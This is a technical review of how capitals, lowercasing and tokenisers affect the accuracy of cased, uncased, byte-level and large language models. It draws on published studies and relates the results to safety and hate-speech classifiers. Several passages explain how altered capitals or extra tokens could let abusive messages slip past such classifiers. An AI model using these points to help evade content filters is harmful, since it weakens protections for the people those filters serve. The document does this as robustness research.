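In other languages, the deleted marks distinguish words. German "schön" ("beautiful") becomes "schon" ("already"). The mark that turns "te" into "de" in Japanese belongs to the same Unicode category, so it is deleted too, and nishio's *Why Google Bert's tokenizer can get muddled sounds* shows the word for "model" becoming "motel". Google Research labels its first multilingual BERT, an uncased model, "Not recommended" and directs users to the cased one.

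### Distinctions that disappear

The proof also shows that if two texts differ only in capitals, a classifier that lowercases its input gives them the same score even when they mean different things, and training cannot change that. "US" and "us" become the same word, as do "WHO" and "who", "IT" and "it", and "Polish" and "polish". A hate-speech classifier that lowercases its input therefore cannot distinguish "I hate Poles", which insults a nationality, from "I hate poles".

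The surrounding words often make the meaning clear, so lowercasing does the most harm in short messages, which have few of them. A cased classifier can use capitals to distinguish meanings only when writers type them. *Tokenizer decasing* notes that users rarely capitalise consistently, and if somebody types "i hate poles" about the nationality, the message is as ambiguous to a cased model as to an uncased one.

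Program code depends on capitals more strictly. In Java, "Thread" and "thread" can be a built-in type and a variable in the same line. In Go, a capital at the start of a name makes it available to other parts of a program. GitHub still folds the case of all the code it indexes, more than 480 terabytes, so that a search finds a name however the user capitalises it. Folding can harm a classifier more than a search if the classifier has to judge what a piece of code does. *MoganBert-TR* normalises code and ordinary language with separate sequences of steps.

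### Capitals as a sign of abuse

People also use capitals for shouting, and lowercasing makes "GET OUT" identical to "get out". Dillitzer and colleagues found that capitalised passages in lower-case text drew more attention in all seven non-reasoning text models they tested. Reasoning before answering weakened the effect. However, more attention to a passage does not necessarily make a model more accurate, and none of their tasks involved detecting abuse.

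There is little evidence on whether capitals help a classifier detect toxic messages. *Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments* (2018) describes an earlier comparison of linguistic features for detecting hate speech, in which short sequences of characters were the most useful single feature, just ahead of short sequences of words. Character sequences can capture capitals if the software preserves them, but they also capture spelling, word endings and punctuation. A direct test would train the same classifier on the same comments twice, once with capitals and once without. It would also need to report errors on harmless messages, since people write headlines, warnings and congratulations in capitals too.

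Even if capitals turned out to be useful, a classifier could not use them and keep the full guarantee. Treating shouting as evidence means giving "GET OUT" and "get out" different scores, so a writer could lower the score by switching off caps lock. A weaker guarantee is possible if the system flags a message whenever either a lowercased model or a case-sensitive model gives it a high enough score. Capitals can then add a flag but never remove one raised by the lowercased model. However, the system also wrongly flags every harmless message that either model scores too high. Other designs store capitalisation separately from the word's token.

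### Lowercasing the input of a cased model

A developer who already has a cased model can lowercase its input. The guarantee then holds, because the proof places no conditions on g, but accuracy may fall. Uncased BERT was trained on lowercased text, which Microsoft's *bert base uncased* lists as 11,038 unpublished books and the English Wikipedia. A cased model was trained on text with ordinary capitals, in which "paris" and "english" are rare. Lowercasing gives the model these rarer forms and leaves its vocabulary entries for "Paris" and "English" unused.

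Google's advice against lowercasing text for cased BERT models looks too strict for a model that gets further training on lowercased text. *To Case or Not to Case* (Lionis, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested this for learned sparse retrieval, a search method in which a language model gives each query and document a weight, usually zero, for every entry in its vocabulary. The search engine multiplies the query's and document's weights for each entry and adds up the products. In a cased model, a weight on "Apple" in the query therefore cannot match a weight on "apple" in the document.

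The researchers fine-tuned cased and uncased versions of BERT and of DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from it, on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages. They trained and tested the cased versions both with and without lowercasing. The table shows each model's mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score across queries, multiplied by 100. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth place, with 0 for anything lower.

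| Model | Uncased | Cased | Cased, with lowercasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35.77 | 31.71 | 35.45 |
| DistilBERT | 35.91 | 31.32 | 35.69 |

Lowercasing closed more than nine-tenths of the gap between the cased and uncased versions of both models, but it closed less of the gap on other tests. On a smaller set of queries with expert relevance judgements, scored with a different measure of ranking quality, it closed only about half of DistilBERT's gap. On thirteen other search collections, which the models had not been trained on, BERT averaged 49.5 in its uncased version, 46.0 in its cased version and 48.2 in its cased version with lowercasing.

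Lionis and colleagues also counted which vocabulary entries received weight. With lowercasing, entries containing capitals made up less than 1% of the output, and in BERT's case the only ones left were "R" and its word-internal form "##R". Setting the weights of all capitalised entries to zero lowered BERT's score only from 35.45 to 35.42, so the cased model had in effect become an uncased one.

These results are encouraging for developers who want to use newer models that exist only in cased versions, but they don't carry over directly to safety classifiers. Most MS MARCO queries are in lower case while the passages have normal capitals. This mismatch puts a cased model at a particular disadvantage, but a classifier doesn't match words between two texts. The researchers also fine-tuned their models for each setting, so their scores don't measure the effect of adding lowercasing to a classifier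 that has already been trained.

*Tokenizer decasing* comes closer to that situation, because it changes the tokenisers of two trained models without retraining them. Decasing adds a lowercasing step and lowercases the vocabulary entries. The entry for "Amsterdam" becomes "amsterdam" and keeps its position, so the model still uses the vector it learned for the city. If the vocabulary already has a lower-case entry, as it would for "Apple" and "apple", a placeholder replaces the capitalised one. Decasing therefore helps only with words that the vocabulary stored solely with capitals. In a BPE tokeniser, the merges need the same changes.

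The author compared the original models, the same models with lowercased input, and the decased versions. One test measured search quality, and the other measured how well the models grouped texts by topic. Higher scores are better in both.

| Model and test | Original | Lowercased input | Decased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, search | 57.68 | 56.01 | 56.13 |
| multilingual-e5, search | 55.4 | 56.2 | 56.5 |
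| ModernBERT, grouping | 50.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| multilingual-e5, grouping | 43.1 | 43.8 | 42.7 |

Lowercasing lowered ModernBERT's score by between 0.8 and 1.7 points and slightly raised that of multilingual-e5. Decasing beat plain lowercasing by 0.1 and 0.3 points in the search test, which is too little to establish a difference in such a small experiment. In the grouping test, decasing made no difference for ModernBERT and lowered the score of multilingual-e5. The author traced the drop to a single data set on which plain lowercasing improved the score by 20 points. Without that data set, the methods ranked in the same order for multilingual-e5 in grouping as in search.

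## How far accuracy falls when only the capitals change

Changing only the capitals in a text can cut a cased classifier's accuracy by almost half, but it doesn't change an uncased classifier's answers. The clearest comparison is in *The Effectiveness of Uncased Tokenization for Clinical Notes* (Paik and von der Wense, 2025), which tested cased and uncased BERT on text by doctors and nurses, who often don't follow the usual rules for capitals.

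### Cased and uncased BERT on clinical notes

Paik and von der Wense started with the smaller cased and uncased BERT models. They also trained copies of both on MIMIC-III, a free database of records from patients in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. They first trained these copies for 200,000 steps, but the uncased model was learning more slowly, so they then trained both for 900,000 steps.

They fine-tuned every model on four clinical tasks and a general one. In MedNLI, the model classifies a statement by whether it follows from a sentence in a patient's notes, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI is the same task with general English. Its "matched" test set has the same kinds of writing as the training data, and its "mismatched" test set has other kinds. In the i2b2 tasks of 2006 and 2014, the model finds names, dates and other details that could identify a patient. In the i2b2 task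 of 2010, it finds medical problems, tests and treatments.

The table shows the scores on text with its original capitals. The MIMIC-III columns give results at 900,000 steps. Scores for MedNLI and MNLI are accuracy, and those for the i2b2 tasks are F1, counting a passage as found only if the model marks its beginning and end exactly.

| Task | Cased | Uncased | Cased + MIMIC-III | Uncased + MIMIC-III |
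|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 78.7 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| i2b2 2006 | 94.0 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.5 |
| i2b2 2010 | 83.7 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| i2b2 2014 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| MNLI, matched | 83.0 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 83.5 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 82.6 |

The cased and uncased models score about the same. The largest gap is 3.2 points in favour of the cased model, on the 2006 task before further training. After 900,000 steps of training on MIMIC-III, the uncased model scores higher on every task, by at most 2.0 points. That 2.0-point difference is on MedNLI, where it amounts to 29 of 1,422 test examples.

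Paik and von der Wense then converted the development sets (labelled examples kept out of training) entirely to capitals or entirely to lower case, and reran the fine-tuned models. The next table shows how many points the cased models lost. It omits the uncased models, which lost none.

| Task | Capitals: cased BERT | Capitals: + 200,000 steps | Capitals: + 900,000 steps | Lower case: cased BERT | Lower case: + 900,000 steps |
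|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 38.1 | 33.9 | 21.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| i2b2 2006 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 19.3 | 13.7 |
| i2b2 2010 | 37.8 | 23.1 | 16.4 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| i2b2 2014 | 19.9 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 10.6 |
| MNLI, matched | 37.8 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 36.4 | 32.2 | 27.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

On MNLI, changing only the capitals reduced the accuracy of cased BERT from 83% to between 45% and 47%. Guessing among the three possible labels would get about a third right, so the model lost most of its advantage over guessing. Scores on ordinary text did not reveal this weakness, since the cased model did slightly better than the uncased one there.

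Lowercasing the text hurt performance only a little on MedNLI and MNLI but a lot on the two tasks of finding identifying details. On the 2006 task, it did more harm than putting the text in all capitals. A capital at the start of a word is good evidence that the word is a name, so a model that relies on capitals misses names in lowercased text.

The further training did not change the tokeniser, so a word in capitals splits into the same pieces before and after it. Yet the loss from changing capitals fell from 38.1 points to 21.5 on MedNLI and from 37.8 to 16.4 on the 2010 task. The simplest explanation is that the model saw more irregular capitals during the further training, because clinical notes contain more of them than the books and encyclopedia articles that BERT learned from. The benefit was smaller on MNLI, which has no clinical text. After 900,000 steps, the cased model still lost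 between 9.8 and 27.3 points.

### Extra tokens and missing text

Irregular capitals also make a cased tokeniser split text into more tokens. On MIMIC-III, the cased tokeniser produced 1.28 billion tokens and the uncased one 1.13 billion, or 11.4% fewer. On C4, a large collection of web pages, the uncased tokeniser produced only about 4% fewer.

Extra tokens do the most damage when they push a text past the model's length limit. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and developers often set a lower limit to save computing time. Paik and von der Wense used 150 for fine-tuning. Software commonly discards anything beyond the limit. Suppose a threatening message takes 120 tokens with ordinary capitals and 200 in full capitals. With a limit of 150, the model never receives the last quarter of the capitalised version, and if the threat is in that quarter, better training won't help the model detect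 it.

In MIMIC-III, 250,761 sentences were longer than 128 tokens with the cased tokeniser and 159,363 with the uncased one, a reduction of 36.4%. The reduction for C4 documents was only 2.3%. Paik and von der Wense argue that this favours uncased models for clinical notes, because a model can often infer a missing capital from context but not text that the software has cut off.

Text cut off at the 150-token limit probably explains little of the accuracy loss in the experiment. Examples in the MedNLI development set average 42 tokens with the cased tokeniser, and the i2b2 averages are between 16 and 21. Capitals would have to more than triple the length of an average example for it to reach the limit. The models evidently received most of the capitalised text and still made more errors.

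### Recent encoders are mostly cased

Paik and von der Wense write that most recent general-purpose encoders, which are models like BERT that turn text into vectors instead of generating text, are uncased. The examples they cite date from 2020 to 2023, and several newer models are cased.

ModernBERT is the best known of these. Its developers explain in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) that most recent encoders had reused BERT's tokeniser, but they chose a modified version of the BPE tokeniser from the language model OLMo, partly because it did better on code. Lionis and colleagues note that ModernBERT exists only in a cased version and describe a general shift towards cased models. *mmBERT* (2025), a multilingual encoder with ModernBERT's architecture, uses the cased tokeniser of Gemma 2.

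It is less clear whether two other encoders lowercase their input. *NeoMME* (2026), which encodes text and images, uses a new BPE tokeniser built from data that included ten programming languages, so it is unlikely to do so. *NeoBERT* (2025) has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, like BERT's, but a vocabulary of that size could be cased or uncased.

A developer who picks a recent encoder for a classifier will therefore usually get a cased tokeniser.

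### Larger language models

Large language models are cased too, but capitals affect them much less than they affect BERT. Dillitzer and colleagues tested nine text-only models and four that also take images. They gave the text-only models multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science), and passages from SQuADv2 in which the model has to find the answer to a question.

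The experiment used fifteen capitalisation patterns. Three apply one style to the whole prompt, which is all in capitals, all in lower case, or has a capital at the start of every word. The other twelve capitalise the correct answer differently from the rest of the prompt. For example, the answer may be in capitals and everything else in lower case, or the answer may have alternating capitals while the rest keeps its original form.

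Seven of the nine text models answer without a separate reasoning stage. Averaged over these seven, putting the whole prompt in capitals lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on ARC and 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro, and raised the SQuADv2 score by 0.7 points. Putting it all in lower case lowered the three scores by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The table shows the ARC results for each model. "Rest" means everything in the prompt except the correct answer.

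| Model | Original text | All capitals | All lower case | Answer in capitals, rest lower case | Answer alternating, rest lower case | Answer lower case, rest alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.79 | 70.94 | 71.79 | 82.05 | 58.97 | 58.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.65 | 75.21 | 73.50 | 83.76 | 41.88 | 74.36 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.86 | 41.88 | 48.72 | 52.99 | 36.75 | 43.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70.09 | 69.23 | 70.09 | 78.63 | 62.39 | 68.38 |
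| Mistral 7B | 75.21 | 71.79 | 73.50 | 84.62 | 61.54 | 70.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.03 | 88.03 | 87.18 | 88.89 | 87.18 | 81.20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94.02 | 93.16 | 93.16 | 95.73 | 89.74 | 92.31 |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/117, so the researchers evidently used 117 questions, each worth 0.85 points. The largest loss from full capitals, 5.98 points for Gemma 3 1B, therefore comes from seven questions. Many of the other differences in the second and third columns come from one or two questions.

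The losses from alternating capitals are too large to be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B had the worst average loss over the three tests, 13.96 points, when the answer was in alternating capitals and everything else was in lower case. It lost 30.8 points on ARC, 8.5 on MMLU-Pro and 2.6 on SQuADv2. Larger models did not necessarily lose less, since Llama 3.1 8B lost more on ARC than Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen2.5 14B lost more than Qwen2.5 7B.

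Putting the answer in full capitals raised accuracy. The largest average gain was 8.95 points, again for Llama 3.1 8B, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. On MMLU-Pro, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 44.2%. But the researchers used the answer key to locate the answer, so the capitals marked the correct option. Someone writing a real prompt would already need to know the answer to do this, so the gains would not occur in ordinary use.

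The same design makes the losses harder to interpret. When only the correct option has alternating capitals, a model may be able to read it but still avoid it because it looks odd. The last two columns of the table support this explanation. Alternating capitals added about 4% to the number of tokens in Qwen2.5 7B's prompts when used only in the answer, and 21% when used everywhere else. Yet five of the seven models did worse with the smaller alteration, and one did equally badly with both. If trouble reading alternating capitals were the main cause, the larger alteration should have done more harm. However, it also left the correct option as the only one with normal capitals, which may have helped models choose it. None of the fifteen patterns puts the entire prompt in alternating capitals, which would have stopped the correct option from standing out.

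### The two reasoning models

Dillitzer and colleagues also tested two models that reason before they answer, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B. The models' accuracy mostly changed by less than 0.5 points, and the researchers conclude that reasoning filters out the effect of capitals.

The ARC scores for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B can't show how much changing the capitals lowers accuracy, because they were near zero on unaltered text and had hardly any room to fall. Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 6.8% of the unaltered questions right and gpt-oss-20B got 0.9%, although guessing among four options would give about 25%. Most likely the test failed to pick up the models' final answers.

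The attention measurements don't support it either. The researchers recorded attention before each model produced its first token, so no reasoning had taken place. The increases look small for the reasoning models mainly because the starting values were small. When the ARC answers were written in alternating capitals, attention on them rose from 0.006 to 0.010 in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 0.061 to 0.104 in Qwen2.5 7B, or roughly 70% in both, allowing for rounding.

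### Fragmentation or emphasis

There are two main explanations for why capitals affect a cased model: the tokeniser splits capitalised words into more pieces (fragmentation), or the model has learned from its training text to associate capitals with emphasis. Dillitzer and colleagues favour the second and regard the effect as largely independent of how a tokeniser splits words.

Some of the paper's arguments are weak. Its three main tests measured attention on the answer by adding up the attention on all the answer's tokens. If a word that gets 2% of the attention as one token is split into five tokens with 1% each, its total rises to 5%, even though each piece gets less than the whole word did. The paper's defence is that the attention gain did not grow with the number of tokens. Putting the answer in alternating capitals raised its attention by 2.75 percentage points in lower-case text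 and by 2.44 points in capitalised text, although the capitalised prompt had more extra tokens. But the answer has the same alternating capitals in both prompts, so the additional tokens are in the surrounding text and the comparison doesn't test the effect of splitting the answer.

Their programming test has a similar gap. Putting the target words in capitals raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5 7B solved from 11.9% to 17.0%. The researchers attribute this increase to the extra attention, but lowercasing the whole prompt, which emphasises nothing, also produced 17.0%.

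Better evidence for emphasis comes from an experiment in which researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B 500 neutral sentences and asked which single word in each it had focused on most. With ordinary capitals, the model named the chosen target word in 12.6% of cases. The figure rose to 93.0% when the target was in capitals and the rest in lower case, and to 76.8% when the target had alternating capitals. When the whole sentence was in capitals, it was only 10.8%. So a word stands out because it contrasts with the surrounding text, as it does for human readers. The pattern shows that the capitals influenced the model's answer, although a model's report about its own focus is not a reliable account of its internal processing.

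To measure the effect of fragmentation separately, researchers have to change the tokens but not the letters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this with three language models on 20 tests. They gave each model the same text in smaller pieces than usual, split either at random or into single characters. The capitals did not change, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the splitting.

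On average, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. Performance generally fell further with finer splits. Two of these models also appear in the study of capitals, so their ARC results can be compared, but the questions and prompts were not identical, so only large differences are informative.

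| Change to the ARC prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same letters, random finer splits | −14.1 | −1.8 |
| Same letters, single characters | −22.4 | −2.6 |
| Whole prompt in capitals | +2.6 | 0.0 |
| Answer in alternating capitals, rest lower case | −30.8 | −0.9 |

Llama is much more sensitive than Qwen both to finer splits and to alternating capitals in the answer, which suggests that fragmentation is part of the cause. It can hardly be the whole cause, because alternating capitals in a few words lowered Llama's accuracy more than splitting the entire prompt into single characters did. Full capitals also split many words but did not lower either model's accuracy, presumably because the training text contained enough text in full capitals for the models to learn the pieces.

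Results may also differ between languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares outputs for different token splits of the same string and finds that models are less robust in some languages than in others.

Emphasis cannot explain cased BERT's losses, because Paik and von der Wense capitalised whole texts, so no word stood out. The remaining explanations are fragmentation of words and too little training on capitalised text. Further training greatly reduced the losses without changing how the tokeniser split words, so too little training accounts for a good part of them. Either cause could explain the rest, since more training might have reduced the losses further.

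Fragmentation seems to make the input harder, and training determines how much of the difficulty remains. Emphasis is a separate effect that appears when only some words are in capitals. A direct test would combine the two methods. Llama 3 splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING", so a researcher could give the model "running" split into "run" and "ning" and compare the results with those for "RUNNING". Any remaining difference would come from the capitals.

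### Relevance to safety classifiers

Neither study of capitals includes safety classifiers, but the result for uncased models still applies to them because it follows from lowercasing and so holds for any task.

For cased safety classifiers, the closest evidence is the losses on MedNLI and MNLI, since in both tasks a fine-tuned BERT model assigns one label to a whole input, as many safety classifiers do. The Polish classifier Baszta, for example, builds on a cased relative of BERT. But the size of the loss depends on the task. To decide whether one sentence contradicts another, a model must understand most of the words in both, whereas recognising a single slur may be enough to flag a message. However, a classifier that relies on a few words may fail completely if it doesn't recognise them in capitals.

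The scores also don't show whether capitals would make a safety classifier miss more threats or block more harmless messages, and these two errors would need different adjustments.

The results for large language models are relevant to systems that use such a model as the classifier. They suggest that full capitals do little harm, at least for the models and tests in the study. They are much weaker evidence about alternating capitals, because a message to a classifier has no correct option that could stand out from the others. Zheng and colleagues found that splitting words did more harm when a model had to choose an option directly than when it wrote a short answer. They suggest that, while writing, a model can draw on its own normally split output. A classifier that produces only a label has no such output.

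Classifiers built on recent cased encoders probably fall somewhere between the two groups. BERT was trained on 13 gigabytes of text, according to the comparison in *NeoBERT*, while ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion tokens, including web pages, where capitals vary much more than in books. ModernBERT's training data should therefore contain more unusual capitals, and a classifier built on it may lose far less than the 38 points, but neither study tested ModernBERT.

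## How subword, character and byte models compare on altered text

Models that read text one byte at a time usually handle altered text better than subword models, but the advantage is often small and depends on the alteration and the language. The most controlled comparison is TokSuite, in which Altıntaş and colleagues trained one byte-level model and thirteen others.

### The TokSuite experiment

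The fourteen models share one architecture and have about a billion parameters each, not counting their vocabulary tables. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens from the same collection, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. If two vocabularies contained the same token, both models started with the same vector for it. The tokenisers came ready-made, mostly from existing models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, so they differ in several ways, including algorithm, vocabulary size and normalisation. The experiment can show that one tokeniser does better than another, but not which feature is responsible.

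A fixed number of tokens covers much less text if each token is a single byte. The byte-level model, which uses the tokeniser of Google's ByT5, was trained on 100 GB of text, while the model with Gemma 2's tokeniser was trained on 471 GB. When the researchers retrained four subword models on identical text, the models' average robustness hardly changed. They did not retrain the byte-level model, so it might have done better with as much text as the others.

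The test starts from 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is", with four possible answers each. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and altered them in ways that resemble real mistakes. With some extra questions on arithmetic and science, the collection has about 5,000 items. The researchers measured robustness by the relative drop in accuracy:

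relative drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered text) / clean accuracy

A negative value means that the model did better on the altered text.

The table shows each new model's accuracy on the unaltered English questions and the relative drop in accuracy for each of five alterations, all in per cent. Models are named after their tokenisers.

| Tokeniser | Clean accuracy | Typing errors | Deleted characters | Homoglyphs | Lower case | Capitalised |
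|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 90 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| TokenMonster | 88 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 1 | −3 |
| Comma | 95 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| XGLM | 95 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 11 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 | 100 | 8 | 17 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Qwen 3 | 95 | 23 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 24 | 18 | 14 | 0 | 16 |
| Aya | 97 | 10 | 19 | 28 | 8 | 15 |
| Average of all fourteen | 95 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 7 | 14 |

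TokSuite has 1,180 English items covering 42 kinds of alteration, or about 28 per kind. A single answer therefore changes a typical result by almost four percentage points, and many of the differences in the table amount to one or two answers.

### Which tokenisers held up

On the English questions, the byte-level model was close to the average. It lost a little less than average to deleted characters and homoglyphs, and a little more to typing errors. It did better on spelling mistakes such as "weak" for "week", losing 6% against an average of 14%. Writing "weak" for "week" made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly, even though both words have their own entries in the vocabularies.

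The byte-level model's advantage was clearer in other languages. Over thirteen tests of noise in the five languages, including typing errors, missing spaces and errors from scanned text, it lost 18% on average, compared with 22% for all the models. The model with Comma's tokeniser, an ordinary BPE tokeniser with 64,000 entries, also lost 18%, so reading bytes was evidently not the only way to get this result.

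TokenMonster had the lowest overall drop, 17% against an average of 24%, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and its developer built it from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that its consistency explains this. For example, it uses the same token for "hello" with or without a leading space. It also looks ahead before choosing a split, so it is less likely to start a word with an unhelpful piece.

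A model with a low relative drop can still have low accuracy. TokenMonster's model had the lowest clean accuracy of the fourteen, 76% over all languages and subjects, compared with an average of 84%. On English typing errors, TokenMonster and Llama 3.2 both lost 8% of their clean accuracy, but TokenMonster started from 88% and Llama from 100%, so their accuracy on the altered questions was roughly 81% and 92%. An operator choosing a filter would normally prefer Llama 3.2.

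Homoglyphs caused an average drop of 11%, less than one might expect. Most of the tokenisers can fall back on bytes, so a Cyrillic letter splits a word into smaller tokens instead of turning it into an unknown token. The same applies to detectors built on RoBERTa, whose vocabulary also contains every byte.

Styled letters, such as full-width, script and circled characters, reduced accuracy much more. The models lost 59% of their accuracy on average, and the byte-level model lost 58%. A mathematical bold letter shares none of its four bytes with the plain letter, so the byte-level model has no overlap to use. XGLM's model lost only 9%, because its tokeniser applies NFKC before splitting the text.

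### Capitals in TokSuite

TokenMonster stood out on capitals because its accuracy hardly changed when the questions were in lower case and rose slightly in the "capitalised" version. In the splits that Altıntaş and colleagues list, TokenMonster turns "Google" into "google" and "CH4" into "ch" and "4", while the other tokenisers keep the capitals inside their tokens.

If TokenMonster discarded capitals, both drops should have been zero. The small differences suggest that it still encodes capitals, most likely as separate markers. But with so few questions, the differences could also come from small mismatches between the clean and altered sets.

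Byte-level ByT5 lost 6% on the capitalised questions, less than half the average of 14%. But Llama 3.2's ordinary subword tokeniser lost 5%, and XGLM's lost 32%. Subword tokenisers vary so much that knowing a model uses one is not enough to predict how well it tolerates capitals. TokSuite does not define "capitalised", which could mean full capitals or a capital at the start of each word.

### The effect of size and training

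Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser affects robustness more than model size or training length does. Their results for noisy English text fit this conclusion less well than the rest, because the average drop shrank as model size increased. With Llama's tokeniser, it was 20% for a model with 300 million parameters, 15% for one with 1 billion and 9% for one with 7 billion.

Commercially developed models, which train on far more text, lost even less. On the same noisy English questions, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters lost 1%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion gained 3%. Both use subword tokenisers. They differ from the TokSuite models in too many ways for a clean comparison, but they show that a model with a subword tokeniser can cope with ordinary typing errors on easy questions. Styled letters were still difficult for both, with Gemma 2 losing 34% and Qwen3 losing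 30%.

### How a byte model reads a word

A byte model's vocabulary consists of the 256 possible bytes and a few special tokens, which is why ByT5's has 259 entries. A character model uses one unit for each character instead. Both split plain English text in the same way, but they differ on letters such as the Turkish "ş", which is one character but two bytes, and on most Chinese characters, which take three bytes each.

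The table shows the bytes of four strings.

| String | Bytes |
|---|---|
| running | 114 117 110 110 105 110 103 |
| runing | 114 117 110 105 110 103 |
| RuNning | 82 117 78 110 105 110 103 |
| RUNNING | 82 85 78 78 73 78 71 |

As a byte sequence, the misspelling "runing" lacks one of the seven bytes in "running" and keeps the other six. "RuNning" differs from "running" in two bytes. An error in one letter leaves the surrounding bytes unchanged, so the model can still use them. In the six-merge BPE example, "running" is a single token and "RuNning" becomes five, so the two share no tokens.

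Writing a word in full capitals changes every byte, so "RUNNING" and "running" differ in all seven. At the start of training, a byte model treats "R" (82) and "r" (114) as no more related than any other two bytes, despite the fixed difference of 32 between them. But the English alphabet has only 26 such pairs, and each occurs in thousands of words, so what the model learns about "R" and "r" from one word can help it with the others. A subword model has to learn the connection separately for each pair of upper-case and lower-case tokens, and many of these tokens are rare.

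A byte model can therefore learn to treat capitals and small letters alike, but without lowercasing nothing guarantees that it will.

### The cost in sequence length

The main disadvantage of byte models is that they split text into many more units. Altıntaş and colleagues counted 4.40 units per English word for ByT5, compared with 1.14 to 1.75 for the other tokenisers. In Farsi, whose letters take two bytes each, ByT5 needed 7.72 units per word.

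About 116 English words would fit within a model's limit of 512 units as bytes, compared with about 445 using the tokeniser of multilingual BERT, which averages 1.15 tokens per word. Attention compares units in pairs, so encoding the same text as bytes, which takes nearly four times as many units, requires almost fifteen times as many comparisons.

One advantage of byte models is that changing the capitals of an English word never changes its number of bytes. "UNBELIEVABLY" and "unbelievably" both take twelve. Writing a message in capitals therefore cannot push the end of it past a byte model's limit, as it can with a cased subword tokeniser.

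### Models that group bytes

Several newer designs reduce the cost by reading bytes with a small model and passing groups of them to a larger one. *Byte Latent Transformer*, by Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) at Meta, calls these groups patches. Unlike tokens, patches do not come from a fixed vocabulary. A small byte model predicts each next byte, and the uncertainty of that prediction decides where a new patch begins. The researchers measure uncertainty by entropy:

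H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the predicted probability of byte v, and the sum covers all possible bytes. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0 if one byte is certain and 1 if only two bytes are possible and they are equally likely. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but after "M" the rest of "Mozart" is easy. A new patch begins where the entropy is high or rises sharply, so the large model uses more computation on the difficult parts of a text.

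The design is less simple than a pure byte model. The small encoder gives each byte some context by adding vectors for the sequences of three to eight bytes that end at that byte. Altering one letter in the middle of a text changes all 33 sequences that contain it (3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8). Altered letters are also harder to predict, so they can move the boundaries between patches.

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, by Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025) of the German company Aleph Alpha, uses a simpler rule and splits the text at spaces. A small encoder turns the bytes of each word into one vector. The main model works on these word vectors, and a small decoder turns its predictions back into bytes. An altered letter changes the vector of one word, but a word in unusual capitals still counts as one word. The main model also processes a shorter sequence, because the training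 text contained about 69 words for every 100 subword tokens.

### Results on HellaSwag

Pagnoni and colleagues tested robustness with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings for a short passage. Random guessing would score 25%. They compared their model with two subword models of the same size, 8 billion parameters. One used the Llama 3 tokeniser and trained on the same data as theirs. The other, Meta's Llama 3.1, trained on about sixteen times as much data.

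They altered the passage, the endings or both, and averaged the three results. "Random case" randomly makes half of the letters capital and half lowercase. "Deletions" removes 10% of the characters, and "repeats" repeats 20% of them up to four times. "Spaced capitals" puts the text in capitals with a space between characters.

| HellaSwag version | Llama 3 tokeniser, same data | Llama 3.1, sixteen times the data | Byte Latent Transformer |
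|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 76.5 | 77.3 |
| Random case | 55.3 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Deletions | 53.8 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| Repeats | 57.0 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| Spaced capitals | 45.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |

With the same training data, the byte model did better on every altered version, leading by 10.4 points on random case and 4.4 points on full capitals. The two models' scores on the original text differed by only 1.5 points, so better general ability explains little of this lead.

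The subword model trained on the same data scored 54.1 points above chance on the original text and 30.3 points above chance on text in random case, so it kept 56% of its advantage over chance. The byte model kept 73%. On text in full capitals, the subword model kept 89% and the byte model 94%, so both handled capitals fairly well.

More training data brought much the same benefit as reading bytes. Llama 3.1 was within a point of the byte model on full capitals, random case and deletions, and beat it on spaced capitals. The paper gives both models an average of 64.3 over the five altered versions, but the byte model's individual scores average 65.1, so the gap is less than a point either way. For a developer choosing among existing models, a subword model trained on much more data may be as robust as a byte model.

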